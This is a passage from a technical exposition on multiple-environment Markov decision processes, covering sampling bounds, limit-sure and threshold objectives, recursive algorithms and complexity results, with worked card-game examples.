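and the calculation for e₂ is the same. Setting this bound to at most ε gives

N ≥ 2·ln(1/ε)/η².

Raskin and Sankur derived this sample size in 2014. In the two-type duplicate-card game, η = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives 2 · 4.605 · 9 = 82.9, which rounds up to the 83 draws mentioned earlier. Hoeffding's inequality gives a larger number than necessary here, since an exact calculation with the binomial distribution shows that 47 draws suffice.

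N grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so extra certainty requires few additional samples. N grows much faster as the differences between the environments shrink, because halving η quadruples it. Each sample can also take more than one step. In the card game, every draw takes two steps, and in a large end component the run may need a long time to return to q.

### Splitting a larger set of environments

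With more than two environments, one test usually separates groups of environments. Chatterjee and colleagues pick a distinguishing pair (q, a) in the common end component, a next state q′ and an environment e. The group K₁ contains the environments in which (q, a) leads to q′ with the same probability as in e, and K₂ contains the rest. The constant η is the smallest positive difference between the probabilities of any transition in two environments. The player chooses K₁ if the observed frequency of q′ is within η/2 of its probability in e.

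If the true environment is in K₁, the frequency can now be too high or too low, so the error bound doubles to 2·exp(−Nη²/2). The safe sample size is 2·ln(2/ε)/η², which is 96 instead of 83 for η = 1/3 and ε = 0.01. The published proof leaves out this factor of 2, but the result still holds with the larger sample.

After the test, the player returns with probability 1 to the state where they started, because the component is an end component in every environment. They then follow a policy σ₁ made for K₁ or σ₂ made for K₂. In every environment of K₁, the combined policy satisfies the objective with at least (1 − ε) times the probability that σ₁ achieves, and likewise for K₂ and σ₂. All states of a distinguishing common end component are therefore limit-sure winning if and only if they are limit-sure winning for K₁ alone and for K₂ alone.

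In the duplicate-card game with three types of card, one type has a second copy. Card 1 comes up with probability 1/2 in e₁ and 1/4 in e₂ and e₃. The player first tests card 1 to distinguish e₁ from e₂ and e₃, then, if necessary, tests card 2 to distinguish e₂ from e₃. To keep the total error probability below 0.01, the player can allow each test an error probability of 0.005. Each card has only two possible probabilities, so the midpoint test works. Each test needs 2 · ln 200 · 16 ≈ 169.5 draws, which rounds up to 170, so the player makes at most 340 draws in total.

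### Evidence from staying in a region

The paper's other example has no common end component to sample in. All its states have priority 1 except the sinks, which the table merges into "win" and "lose".

| State and action | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| q₁, any action | q₂ | q₂ |
| q₂, action a | q₁ or win, each 1/2 | q₁ |
| q₂, action b | lose | win |

Any positive probabilities would work in place of 1/2. In e₂, the states q₁ and q₂ with action a form an end component, and the run stays there for as long as the player repeats a. In e₁, repeating a eventually leads to "win" with probability 1.

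A good policy is to play action a n times and then play b if the run has not reached "win". In e₂, this policy always wins. In e₁, it fails only if all n attempts lead back to q₁, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 7, this is 1/128, or about 0.008. A return to q₁ is possible in both environments, so no single return excludes e₁, but a long series of returns makes e₁ very unlikely.

The trial carries no risk because leaving the region in e₁ means winning. If a led to "lose" instead, the player could learn just as much from it but would have to risk losing.

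Raskin and Sankur give a general bound for this kind of evidence. Suppose that, in one environment, the run leaves a region within n steps with probability at least pⁿ, wherever in the region it is. Here n is the number of states and p the smallest positive transition probability. The run then stays for

n · ⌈ln ε / ln(1 − pⁿ)⌉

steps with probability at most ε. With n = 10, p = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, this is 47,140 steps. The number can grow exponentially with n, for example when leaving takes a run of n lucky moves and one unlucky move sends the player back to the start.

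### Safe actions

Let W be the set of limit-sure winning states. From here on, the model is in revealed form, so every revealing transition leads to "win" or "lose". Chatterjee and colleagues call an action at a state of W limit-sure safe if it cannot lead out of W in any environment. They prove that every state of W has such an action.

For each state outside W, there is a margin such that every policy starting there fails with at least that probability in some environment. Let ε₀ be the smallest of these margins and ν the smallest positive transition probability. Now suppose that every action at some state q in W can lead out of W in at least one environment. Any policy must play some action at q with probability at least 1/|A|. In some environment, that action leads to a state t outside W with probability at least ν.

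- If t is "lose", the policy fails in that environment with probability at least ν/|A|.
- Otherwise, the transition to t is not revealing, so it is possible in every environment. In one of them, the policy fails from t with probability at least ε₀.

Either way, the policy fails in some environment with probability at least ν·ε₀/|A|. This bound is the same for all policies, so q cannot be limit-sure winning, which contradicts the assumption.

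A policy that satisfies the objective with probability one never leaves the winning region. For limit-sure winning, this rule is too strict. In the last example, W consists of q₁, q₂ and "win". At q₂, action a is safe and action b is not, because b loses in e₁. A player who only takes safe actions therefore repeats a forever and never wins in e₂. To win in both environments, the player must collect enough evidence against e₁ and then take b.

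### Where safe play ends up

Suppose a policy chooses uniformly at random among the safe actions at every state of W. In any environment, its run settles with probability 1 in some end component D, and there are three cases.

- If D is not an end component in some other environment, staying in D is evidence against that environment.
- If D is a common end component with a distinguishing pair, the player can sample the pair and split the set of environments.
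- If D is a common end component without a distinguishing pair, the player can learn nothing there, but D is almost-sure winning.

To prove the third case, suppose D is not almost-sure winning. Safe actions do not lead out of D, so a player who takes only safe actions fails with probability 1. To win, the player must eventually take an unsafe action. Until then, every history has the same probability in all environments, because the transition probabilities in D are the same, so the player has no evidence about which environment to protect.

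Each time the player takes an unsafe action, the run reaches a state outside W with probability at least ν in some environment where the policy then fails with probability at least ε₀. Since there are |E| environments, at least a fraction 1/|E| of the unsafe choices risk failure in the same environment. Every policy therefore fails with probability at least ν·ε₀/|E| in some environment, so D could not be limit-sure winning. But D must be limit-sure winning, because safe actions never lead out of W.

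### The characterisation

Chatterjee and colleagues turn these cases into an exact description of the limit-sure winning states. Let LS and AS stand for the sets of limit-sure and almost-sure winning states, M[e] for the MDP of environment e, and T_e for the set of states that are limit-sure winning once e is removed from the MEMDP. Then

LS(M, φ) = AS(M, Reach(∪_e AS(M[e], φ ∩ Safe(T_e)))).

The inner part of the formula defines what we can call trial states. From a trial state for e, the player has a policy that always keeps the run in T_e and satisfies φ with probability 1 if e is the true environment. The player can act as if e were the true environment and, if it seems not to be, still switch to a policy for the remaining environments. According to the formula, a state is limit-sure winning exactly when a single policy reaches a trial state with probability 1 in every environment. Different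 runs may reach trial states for different e.

The condition Safe(T_e) must hold in all environments, although the formula states it only for M[e]. Suppose the player in the two-type card game must guess without drawing a card. In M[e₁], "guess 1" wins and never leaves T_{e₁}, so a literal reading would make the starting state a trial state. A blind guess would then count as limit-sure winning, although it cannot guarantee a winning probability above 1/2. Under the intended reading, "guess 1" does not qualify because it can lead to "lose" in e₂.

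The formula requires that there are at least two environments, the model is in revealed form, and no distinguishing common end component is limit-sure winning. The four-state example shows why the last condition matters. The only action that is safe in both environments is c, and repeating it never reaches the target. Neither q₁ nor q₂ is a trial state, yet the player can win from either with probability arbitrarily close to 1 by sampling. The algorithm therefore has to deal with such components first.

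### Why the characterisation holds

One half of the proof starts from a limit-sure winning state and follows the policy that chooses uniformly among safe actions. In every environment, the run settles with probability 1 in an end component D contained in W. The proof must then show that the states of D are trial states.

If D is a common end component, it has no distinguishing pair, because the preconditions exclude distinguishing components that are limit-sure winning. By the argument above, D is then almost-sure winning. The player can satisfy φ without leaving D, so the states of D are trial states.

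Suppose D is not an end component in some environment e. As in the almost-sure proof, e has all of D's transitions, so it must also have others that lead out of D. These other transitions are revealing, and they lead to "win" because safe actions never lead to "lose". The run therefore reaches "win" with probability 1 in e and stays in W, which is part of T_e, in every environment. So the states of D are again trial states, this time for e.

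For the other half, suppose that some policy reaches a trial state with probability 1 in every environment. Given ε, the player can do the following:

1. Follow this policy until the run reaches a trial state t for some environment e.
2. From t, play the trial policy for e for k·|Q| steps, where k is large enough that (1 − ν^|Q|)^k ≤ ε.
3. If the run is now in an end component where the trial policy settles in e, keep playing that policy forever. Otherwise, switch to a policy that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε in every environment except e. Such a policy exists because the run is still in T_e.

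If e is the true environment, each block of |Q| steps brings the run to one of these end components with probability at least ν^|Q|. The player gives up on e too early with probability at most ε, and otherwise wins with probability 1.

If the true environment is some f other than e, the player may still continue with the trial policy for e, and then wins with probability 1 by the same argument as for almost-sure parity. If the player switches instead, the new policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. The player therefore wins with probability at least 1 − ε in every case.

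### The recursive algorithm

The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues follows this structure. For a single environment, it solves an ordinary MDP, where limit-sure and almost-sure winning coincide. For a larger set E, it proceeds as follows:

1. Put the model in revealed form as in the almost-sure algorithm, except that the recursive calls test for limit-sure winning.
2. Compute the maximal common end components. In revealed form, these are exactly the maximal end components of the union of all environments, so a standard MDP algorithm finds them.
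3. For each component with a distinguishing pair, split E into K₁ and K₂ and call the algorithm on both sets. If the whole component is limit-sure winning for both, replace it by the sink "win".
4. For each environment e, call the algorithm on E without e to obtain T_e. Then compute the trial states for e with an ordinary MDP algorithm, using only actions that keep the run in T_e in every environment.
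5. Find the states from which one policy reaches a trial state almost surely in every environment, with the algorithm for almost-sure reachability.

The replacement in step 3 is valid because combining policies with small errors keeps the total error small. If one policy has probability at least 1 − ε/2 of either reaching the component or satisfying φ anyway, and another wins from the component with probability at least 1 − ε/2, then the combination succeeds with probability at least (1 − ε/2)², which is more than 1 − ε. Testing maximal components is enough, because if a smaller distinguishing component is limit-sure winning, the player can reach it with probability 1 from anywhere in the maximal one.

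In the three-card duplicate-card game, sampling forms a distinguishing common end component. Step 3 calls the algorithm on {e₁} and {e₂, e₃}, and the second call splits its set again. When only one environment remains, the player names the right card, so all the calls succeed and the algorithm replaces the component with "win".

### Choosing the order

With several environments, the player may have to test them in a particular order. Suppose a machine has one of three faults, and a technician can try three repairs. The technician can learn which fault the machine has only from its response to a repair.

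| Action | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Fault 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | repaired or unchanged, each 1/2 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Recalibrate | ruined or unchanged, each 1/2 | repaired or unchanged, each 1/2 | unchanged |
| Replace a part | ruined | ruined | repaired |

The technician should restart the machine several times, then recalibrate it several times, and finally replace the part. With seven restarts and seven recalibrations, the technician fails with probability at most 1/128, whatever the fault. If the technician started with recalibration instead, the first attempt would ruin a machine with fault 1 half of the time.

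The algorithm finds this order through its recursive calls. With all three faults possible, the broken machine is a trial state only for fault 1, because restarting is the only action that can never ruin it. The algorithm then calls itself on faults 2 and 3 to check that the technician can still succeed after giving up on fault 1. Recalibrating is now safe, so the broken machine is a trial state for fault 2. After that, only fault 3 remains, and replacing the part repairs the machine.

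### Complexity

As in the almost-sure case, the nested calls need only polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, by the same translation from quantified Boolean formulas as for almost-sure reachability. The MEMDPs in that translation have no cycles except at the sinks, so a policy's probability of success depends continuously on finitely many action probabilities. If policies can come arbitrarily close to probability 1, some policy therefore achieves it, so limit-sure and almost-sure winning coincide in these models.

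Limit-sure parity is therefore PSPACE-complete for MEMDPs, while for POMDPs even limit-sure reachability is undecidable.

If the algorithm stores its results, it has to process each of the 2^|E| subsets of E only once. For each subset, the most expensive part is almost-sure reachability in step 5, for which Chatterjee and colleagues use their general bound with its own factor 2^|E|. Their total is

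O(|Q|⁴ · |E| · |A| · 2^(2|E|)).

For a fixed number of environments, this bound is polynomial. With ten environments, its exponential factor is about a million, compared with 1,024 for almost-sure parity. By step 5, however, all revealing transitions lead to sinks, so the almost-sure algorithm can classify them without recursion, which makes one of the two factors 2^|E| unnecessary.

For an LTL objective, the algorithm runs on the product with a parity automaton, as in the almost-sure case.

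### What the answer depends on

The algorithm uses the exact value of a probability only to check whether it is the same in two environments. The answer therefore depends on which transitions are possible and which probabilities are equal, but not on how large the differences are.

If the two decks gave card 1 with probabilities 0.5005 and 0.4995, the duplicate-card game would still be limit-sure winning. But η would be 0.001, and the formula would give about 9.2 million draws for ε = 0.01.

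When the transition functions are estimated from data, two estimates of the same probability will rarely agree exactly. The algorithm treats any difference as a way to tell the environments apart, so a positive answer may be due to estimation error, and the player would then be sampling to detect a difference that does not exist.

### The algorithm for two environments

Raskin and Sankur solved the two-environment case in polynomial time in 2014. Their algorithm for reachability also starts with the revealed form and the common end components, which they call double end components. In a distinguishing component, the player can identify the true environment by sampling, so the algorithm replaces the component with a choice-free state that leads to a winning sink with the best probability achievable in that environment. It contracts each non-distinguishing component to a single state where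 the player can either stay forever or leave.

After these steps, the run almost surely leaves any remaining end component of one environment, apart from single sinks, when played in the other environment. Raskin and Sankur call such a component of e₂ good if choosing uniformly among its actions wins almost surely in e₁. In the example with q₁ and q₂, the two states with action a form a good end component of e₂. If the player can also win from the component in e₂, the algorithm turns it into a target. It does the same with e₁ and e₂ exchanged, and then solves almost-sure reachability.

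To find the good components, the algorithm takes each maximal end component of e₂ and keeps the states from which the player can avoid every exit except those that lead to a win in e₁. The good components are the end components of what remains. Raskin and Sankur extend the result to safety and parity objectives.

Good end components serve the same purpose as trial states in the 2025 algorithm. With only two environments, ruling out one leaves an ordinary MDP, so recursion is unnecessary. The player may have to rule out several in turn when there are more environments, and the sets T_e record where this is still possible.

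## Guaranteeing a given probability in every environment

The algorithms for probability one depend only on which transitions are possible and, for limit-sure winning, which probabilities are equal. Whether a policy can reach a threshold such as 0.8 also depends on how large the probabilities are. Suppose that, after each draw in the two-type duplicate-card game, the player is forced to guess with probability 1/10. The best policy is to keep drawing until then and name the more frequent type, tossing a coin if there is a tie. It wins with probability 0.815 in both environments. If the chance of a forced guess is 1/100, the same transitions are possible, but the player wins with probability 0.964.

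### Trading one environment against another

When the required probability is 1, the player never has to choose between environments, because failing in any of them is unacceptable. When it is below 1, a policy can often raise its probability of success in one environment by lowering it in another. This makes it impossible to compute the best guarantee one state at a time.

The one-draw game with unequal decks shows why. After seeing a card, the player can guarantee a win probability of at most 1/2 from then on, by tossing a coin. A player who does this after either card wins with probability 1/2 overall. The optimal policy guarantees 15/23 by always guessing 1 after card 1 and guessing 1 with probability 3/23 after card 2. The choice after card 1 guarantees nothing by itself, because it always loses in e₂. It is optimal only because the choice after card 2 usually wins in e₂.

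The same difficulty affects revealing transitions. With two environments, a revealing transition leaves only one, an ordinary MDP, so an algorithm can replace the rest of the run with the best probability of success in that MDP. With more environments, several may remain. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that a recursive call then cannot determine which combination of probabilities to aim for, because this depends on what the policy achieves elsewhere.

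### Several targets in one model

A trade-off alone does not make a problem hard. In multi-objective reachability, a policy for a single MDP must reach each of several target sets with at least a given probability. Raskin and Sankur note that this is a special case of their model if each environment may have its own target, with the same transitions in every environment. Kousha Etessami and others had already given polynomial-time algorithms for the case where the targets are absorbing, so that a run can reach only one of them.

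This problem can be solved with a linear programme whose variables y(q, a) are the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state q. For each state, the expected number of departures equals the expected number of arrivals, plus 1 if it is the starting state. These conditions and the probability of reaching each target are linear in y(q, a).

With different transition probabilities, each environment e needs its own unknowns y_e(q, a). The policy must still be the same in all of them. For a memoryless policy, this means that actions a and a′ occur in the same ratio at q in every environment:

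y₁(q, a) · y₂(q, a′) = y₁(q, a′) · y₂(q, a).

This condition contains products of unknowns, so the programme is no longer linear. Raskin and Sankur prove that the threshold problem itself is NP-hard for two environments, even if the model has no cycles apart from self-loops at sinks and all targets are absorbing.

### The proof with the numbers 2, 3 and 6

The proof uses the Product-Partition problem, which is to decide whether a given list of positive integers can be split into two groups with the same product. The list 2, 3, 6 can be, because 2 · 3 = 6. The problem is NP-hard even if each number v is written in unary, as a string of v marks.

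The MEMDP has one stage for each number v. The run goes through the stages in order and finishes in the sink "end", unless it drops into the sink "out" on the way.

| Stage and action | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| v, action a | next stage with probability 1/v, otherwise out | next stage |
| v, action b | next stage | next stage with probability 1/v, otherwise out |

A pure policy plays either a or b at each number. In e₁, it reaches "end" with probability 1 divided by the product of the numbers where it plays a. In e₂, the probability is 1 divided by the product of the numbers where it plays b. The two probabilities always multiply to 1/36.

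| Numbers where the policy plays a | Reaches "end" in e₁ | Reaches "end" in e₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1/36 | 0.514 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/18 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 0.208 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.167 |

The four remaining policies swap a and b, which exchanges the two environments.

The player must be able to meet the objective exactly when an equal split exists. Raskin and Sankur's preprint first makes "end" the target, with a threshold of 1/6 in each environment. This does not work, because a randomised policy can meet that threshold whether or not an equal split exists. A player who tosses a coin before the run to choose between "always a" and "always b" reaches "end" with probability 37/72 (about 0.51) in both environments. The same policy exceeds the threshold for any list of numbers with a product above 1.

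The last part of the proof uses the other sink, "out", which the player must now reach with probability at least 5/6 in each environment. The probability of reaching "end" can therefore be at most 1/6 in each. Randomising no longer helps, because every pure policy reaches "end" with an average probability of at least 1/6 over the two environments. This follows from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, by which two positive numbers whose product is 1/36 have an average of at least 1/6, with equality only if both are 1/6.

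This extends to all policies because every policy in this model is a mixture of pure ones. The run visits the stages in a fixed order, so there are eight possible sequences of actions, and a randomised policy gives each sequence a weight that does not depend on the environment. If the mixture reaches "end" with probability at most 1/6 in both environments, its average over the two must be exactly 1/6, so every pure policy in it must reach "end" with probability 1/6 in both environments and is therefore an equal split.

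For a general list with product V, the threshold is 1 − 1/√V. If V is not a perfect square, no equal split exists, so the answer is "no". Avoiding "end" is a safety objective that is equivalent to reaching "out" in this model, so the threshold problem for safety is also NP-hard. The proof also holds when policies must be memoryless, because a run visits each stage only once.

### The gap problem is hard as well

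An approximation would be enough to solve Product-Partition if lists without an equal split always missed the threshold by a known margin. The list 2, 2, 9 also has the product 36, but no equal split. Its closest split is 4 against 9. A player who tosses a coin between this split and its mirror image reaches "end" with probability

½ · (1/4 + 1/9) = 13/72

in both environments. This exceeds 1/6 by 1/72, so the universal value for reaching "out" is 59/72 instead of 5/6.

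No list without an equal split can come closer. If x and y are different integers with product V, and √V is an integer, then x + y is at least 2√V + 1, so the average of 1/x and 1/y, which equals (x + y)/(2V), is at least 1/√V + 1/(2V). An algorithm for the gap problem with any ε below 1/(2V) must therefore answer "yes" if an equal split exists and "no" otherwise.

Raskin and Sankur prove the hardness of the gap problem with "out" as the target, but they allow any ε below 1/(4√V). For V = 36 this bound is 1/24, which is larger than the actual margin of 1/72, and the list 2, 2, 9 is a counterexample to their lemma. The theorem holds with the smaller ε. Since ε has to be about as small as 1/V, the proof does not cover a fixed precision such as 0.01. It does apply when ε is written in binary, because 1/(3V) then takes few digits.

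### Approximation by bounding the policy's memory

Raskin and Sankur solved the gap problem for two environments in 2014 by searching for a policy with a bounded memory. Such a policy has K possible memory contents. In state q with memory content m, it takes action a and changes its memory to m′ with probability p_{q,m}(a, m′). Let x_{q,m} be the probability of reaching the target from there in e₁. Then

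x_{q,m} = Σ p_{q,m}(a, m′) · δ₁(q, a)(q′) · x_{q′,m′},

where the sum runs over all a, m′ and q′. The probabilities y_{q,m} for e₂ satisfy the same equations with δ₂ in place of δ₁. The unknowns p appear in both systems, which forces the policy to be the same in both environments.

The equations contain products of two unknowns, but an algorithm can decide in polynomial space whether such a system has a solution. It first guesses the states from which the target is out of reach and sets their values to 0. Without this step, a state that only leads back to itself would give the equation x = x, which any number solves. For a memory size K written in unary, the algorithm decides in PSPACE whether some policy of that size meets the thresholds exactly.

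It remains to find a K for which the loss is at most ε. Raskin and Sankur first contract the common end components, as they do for limit-sure winning. Afterwards, from any state and under any policy, the run reaches a sink or visits a distinguishing pair within |Q| steps with probability at least p^|Q|, where p is the smallest positive transition probability. Otherwise the run could stay in a common end component that the contraction should have removed.

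Given any policy σ, a finite-memory policy can therefore imitate it. It first copies σ for a large number L of steps. By then, with high probability, the run has reached a sink or visited some distinguishing pair often enough to identify the environment. In the latter case, the policy switches to an optimal policy for the environment indicated by the observed frequency. If the guess is right, σ could not have done better from that point on.

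To copy σ for L steps, the policy may have to remember the whole history, and L can be exponential in the number of states. The proof takes

L = |Q| · (2·|Q|·|A| / (p^|Q|·η²))² · ln³(1/ε),

where η is again the smallest positive difference between the probabilities of a transition in the two environments. With five states, three actions, p = η = 1/3 and ε = 0.01, this is about two trillion steps. The number of possible histories is exponential in L, so K is doubly exponential in the size of the input, and so is the space the algorithm needs.

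The result also covers parity objectives, because Raskin and Sankur reduce them to reachability in polynomial time. The reduction adds an action to every end component that exists in only one of the environments. In that environment, the action wins with the best probability achievable from the component, and in the other environment it loses. The player gives up little by taking this action, since a run that stays in the component for long is already strong evidence for the environment that has it.

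### Any number of environments

Chatterjee and colleagues extended this approach to any number of environments in 2025. They again prove that, for any policy, some finite-memory policy comes within ε of it in every environment, and then search for a policy of that size. They prove this by induction on the number of environments, because the evidence may rule out only some of them.

In a common end component without a distinguishing pair, the player can spend any amount of time without learning anything about the environment, so the proof collapses each maximal such component into a single state. From this state, the player can either take one of the actions that can lead out of the component or take the action "stay", which leads to a winning sink if the component is winning and a losing sink otherwise. The collapsed model has the same values as the original. A policy with memory size m for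 the collapsed model becomes one with memory size m + |Q| · |A| for the original, where the player needs the extra memory to reach the chosen exit.

In the collapsed model, a long enough run almost certainly reaches a sink, enters a distinguishing common end component where the player can sample as often as they like, or collects many samples along the way. Each sample may come from a different state-action pair, and the policy may choose the next pair based on earlier results. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that for k chosen pairs, more than k³/(ε·η²) samples in total are enough to give a correct classification with probability at least 1 − ε. The player can then discard some environments and continue with a finite-memory policy for the rest.

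The algorithm does not perform the collapsing construction, which is used only to prove the memory bound. Like the 2014 algorithm, it needs doubly exponential space.

### Fixing a prior first

In 2026, Bordais and Raskin replaced the search over large policies with a recursion over beliefs. They first approximate the prior value for a given prior b. With a prior, the best continuation after any history is the one with the highest average under the updated belief. In the game with unequal decks, the player can therefore work out the right guess after each card separately and no longer has to balance what happens after different cards.

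A run can pass through infinitely many beliefs. To avoid following them all, the algorithm drops an environment once its weight is small.

Dropping is safe because changing the prior from b to b′ changes the prior value by at most ½ · Σ |b(e) − b′(e)|.

The algorithm drops an environment of weight w by moving that weight to another environment. For example, (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) becomes (0.92, 0.08, 0). One weight falls by w and another rises by w, so the prior value changes by at most w, which is 0.02 here.

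### How long evidence can remain inconclusive

The algorithm also needs a bound on how long all the weights can stay above a small ε. The belief changes only at distinguishing pairs, so only visits to those pairs count. Bordais and Raskin prove that there is a number m such that, in every environment and under every policy, the probability of visiting m distinguishing pairs while all weights stay above ε is at most ε.

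For the proof, let e be the true environment and f a rival. Each step from q to q′ with action a multiplies the odds of f against e by δ_f(q, a)(q′)/δ_e(q, a)(q′). The base-2 logarithm of the odds therefore changes by the logarithm of this factor. Suppose for now that e and f allow the same transitions. The expected change in environment e is

Σ δ_e(q, a)(q′) · log₂(δ_f(q, a)(q′)/δ_e(q, a)(q′)),

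where the sum runs over q′. It is 0 if the two distributions are equal and negative otherwise, again because a geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean. In the duplicate-card game with e₁ as the true environment, the logarithm falls by 1 with probability 2/3 and rises by 1 with probability 1/3, for an expected change of −1/3 per draw.

With a sharper form of the inequality of means, Bordais and Raskin find a constant κ > 0 such that the expected change is at most −κ at every distinguishing pair. It depends only on the smallest positive probability p and the smallest ratio r above 1 between the probabilities of the same transition in two environments:

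κ = −log₂(1 − p · min((√r − 1)², 1)).

In the card game, p = 1/3 and r = 2, so κ is about 0.085. The general formula therefore underestimates the speed of learning in this game by a factor of four.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly

The odds can fall on average without almost certainly becoming small after n visits. Hoeffding's inequality would bound the deviation from the average if the n changes were independent, as they are when a player repeats a single test n times. In general, however, a policy chooses the next state-action pair after seeing the earlier results, so the distribution of one change depends on the changes before it. The number of visits is also not fixed in advance. For example, a player may repeat a test until it first succeeds and then leave for good. If the test succeeds half of the time, this player sees a success rate of 100 per cent with probability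 1/2.

Bordais and Raskin therefore adapt the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. Let Xᵢ be the change at the i-th visit, and let c be the difference between the largest and smallest possible changes.

1. Whatever has happened before, the expected value of Xᵢ is at most −κ. Hoeffding's lemma, the main step of the original proof, then bounds the conditional expectation of exp(s·(Xᵢ + κ)) by exp(s²c²/8) for every s > 0.
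2. Since the bound holds after every history, the bounds for successive visits multiply. The expectation of exp(s·(X₁ + … + Xₙ + nκ)) is at most exp(n·s²c²/8), with no need for independence.
3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that X₁ + … + Xₙ is at least −nκ + t is at most exp(−s·t + n·s²c²/8). The choice s = 4t/(n·c²) makes this as small as possible.

The result is

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ ≥ −nκ + t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(n·c²)),

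which has the same form as the original inequality. To deal with runs that never make n visits, the proof assigns them a very low total −M and lets M grow without bound, so that they contribute nothing.

In the duplicate-card game, the expected change is −1/3 and c = 2. The weight of the wrong deck is at most 0.01 once the logarithm of its odds is below −6.63. By the inequality, 120 draws starting from even odds achieve this with probability at least 0.99.

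Distinguishing pairs need separate treatment when an outcome is possible in e but not in f, because the logarithm for that outcome would be minus infinity. Each visit to such a pair has a probability of at least p of producing that outcome and ruling out f. The probability that f has not been ruled out after n₁ visits is therefore at most (1 − p)^n₁. Until f is ruled out, each of these visits can raise its odds, but only by a bounded factor, so the proof requires enough visits to the other pairs to compensate.

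With more than two environments, a distinguishing pair may not separate e from every other environment, but it separates e from at least one, because otherwise all environments would agree on that pair. So among m visits to such pairs, some environment f differs from e in at least m/|E| of them, and the argument applies to that f.

m is polynomial in |E|, in log(1/ε) and in 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the largest number of bits in any transition probability. For the duplicate-card game with ε = 0.01, the general formula gives about 20,600 visits, while the direct calculation gives 120. The general formula gives more because it uses a worst-case estimate at every step.

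### The recursion

To approximate the prior value to within γ, the algorithm receives a belief b and a counter n, which starts at the number m for ε = γ/(3·|E|). It returns a value for every state, as follows:

1. If only one environment has positive weight, solve the ordinary MDP for that environment.
2. If the counter is 0 or the smallest positive weight is at most γ/(3·|E|), drop the environment with the smallest weight, reset the counter to m, and start again with the new belief.
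3. Otherwise, go through every distinguishing pair (q, a) and every next state q′ that is possible under b. Update the belief by Bayes' rule and call the algorithm to find the value v of q′ under the new belief. Lower the counter by 1 for this call, or reset it to m if the update has ruled out an environment.
4. Build an ordinary MDP in which each of these transitions leads to the sink "win" with probability v and to "lose" with probability 1 − v. Solve this MDP for the parity objective and return its values.

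Step 4 works because the belief stays the same until the next visit to a distinguishing pair. Until then, all the environments have the same transition probabilities, and the player faces a single known MDP. (The preprint's pseudo-code resets the counter to γ/(3·|E|) instead of m in step 3, but the accompanying text is correct.)

The total error is less than γ. The algorithm drops at most |E| − 1 environments along any run. Dropping an environment because its weight is small adds at most γ/(3·|E|) to the error. Dropping one because the counter has run out can add more, but m is chosen so that this happens with probability at most γ/(3·|E|) each time.

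In the game where each draw forces a guess with probability 1/10, let the prior be even and γ = 0.06. The algorithm then drops a deck when its weight is at most 0.01. When one type leads by six cards, the odds are 64 to 1 and the less likely deck has a weight of about 0.015. At a lead of seven, the odds are 128 to 1 and the weight is about 0.008, so the algorithm drops that deck. This leaves 13 beliefs between the two cut-off points. At a cut-off point, the algorithm treats the player as certain to win, although the true probability is a little lower. The computed value therefore exceeds the correct value, 0.815, by less than 0.002.

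The recursion is at most |E| · m calls deep, and each call stores a belief whose length in bits grows linearly with the depth. The algorithm discards the results of finished calls, so it needs space polynomial in m and the size of the input. The running time can still be exponential in m, because the calls branch at every level.

If probabilities are written in unary, so that 1/1000 takes about a thousand symbols, m is polynomial in the input length. In binary, 1/1000 takes only about ten digits, and m can be exponential in the input length. The gap problem for the prior value is therefore in PSPACE with unary probabilities and in EXPSPACE with binary ones. To solve it, the algorithm approximates the value to within ε/3 and answers "yes" if the result is at least α − ε/2.

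### From the prior value to the worst case

Since the universal value is the lowest prior value over all priors, an algorithm can approximate it by computing the prior value at many priors, and continuity limits how many it needs. Suppose every prior lies within ε/4 of a point on a grid, and the algorithm computes the prior value at each grid point to within ε/4. The smallest result is then at most ε/4 below the universal value and at most ε/2 above it, so comparing it with α − 3ε/8 solves the gap problem.

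The number of grid points is exponential in |E| and in the number of bits of ε. But the algorithm can check them one at a time and store only the smallest result, so the PSPACE and EXPSPACE bounds carry over to the universal value. In the one-draw game with unequal decks, the lowest prior value on a grid with steps of 0.02 is 0.654, which occurs where e₁ has weight 0.64 and is about 0.002 above the universal value.

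With two environments, the search needs far fewer priors. Each policy's average success is linear in x, the weight of e₁. The prior value is the upper envelope of these lines, so it is convex and any local minimum is also the global minimum. Bordais and Raskin evaluate the prior value at two points that divide the current interval into thirds, then discard the outer third next to the higher value. For the unequal decks, the prior value is 0.70 at x = 1/3 and 0.667 at x = 2/3, so the minimum cannot lie below 1/3. After twelve rounds, the interval is shorter than 0.01.

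This search also implies that the gap problem for priors has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. If it had one, a polynomial number of calls to that algorithm would approximate the universal value for two environments closely enough to solve Product-Partition, which is NP-hard.

### Matching lower bounds

When there are many environments, the translation from quantified Boolean formulas gives a stronger lower bound than Product-Partition. If the formula is true, the universal value is 1. If it is false, then for every pure policy, some combination of values for the ∀ variables makes a clause false, and the policy fails in that clause's environment. With n such variables, this combination has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The failure probabilities of a pure policy over all environments therefore sum to at least 2⁻ⁿ, and the same holds for any mixture of pure policies. Every policy therefore fails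 with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ/|E| in at least one environment.

For the false formula ∃y ∀x [(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)], this bound is 1/4. A player who chooses y by tossing a coin fails with probability 1/4 in both environments, so the universal value is 3/4.

A gap algorithm with α slightly below 1 and ε below this margin can thus decide whether the formula is true. All transition probabilities in the translation are 1 or 1/2, so writing them in unary does not lengthen the input. The following table summarizes these bounds for inputs with α and ε in binary.

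| Gap problem for the universal value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Two environments, unary probabilities | NP-hard | PSPACE |
| Two environments, binary probabilities | NP-hard | EXPSPACE |
| Any number, unary probabilities | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE |
| Any number, binary probabilities | PSPACE-hard | EXPSPACE |

The bounds match only in the third row, where the problem is PSPACE-complete. Both hardness proofs need an ε that is exponentially small in the size of the input, so neither shows hardness for a fixed ε.

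### Meeting a threshold exactly

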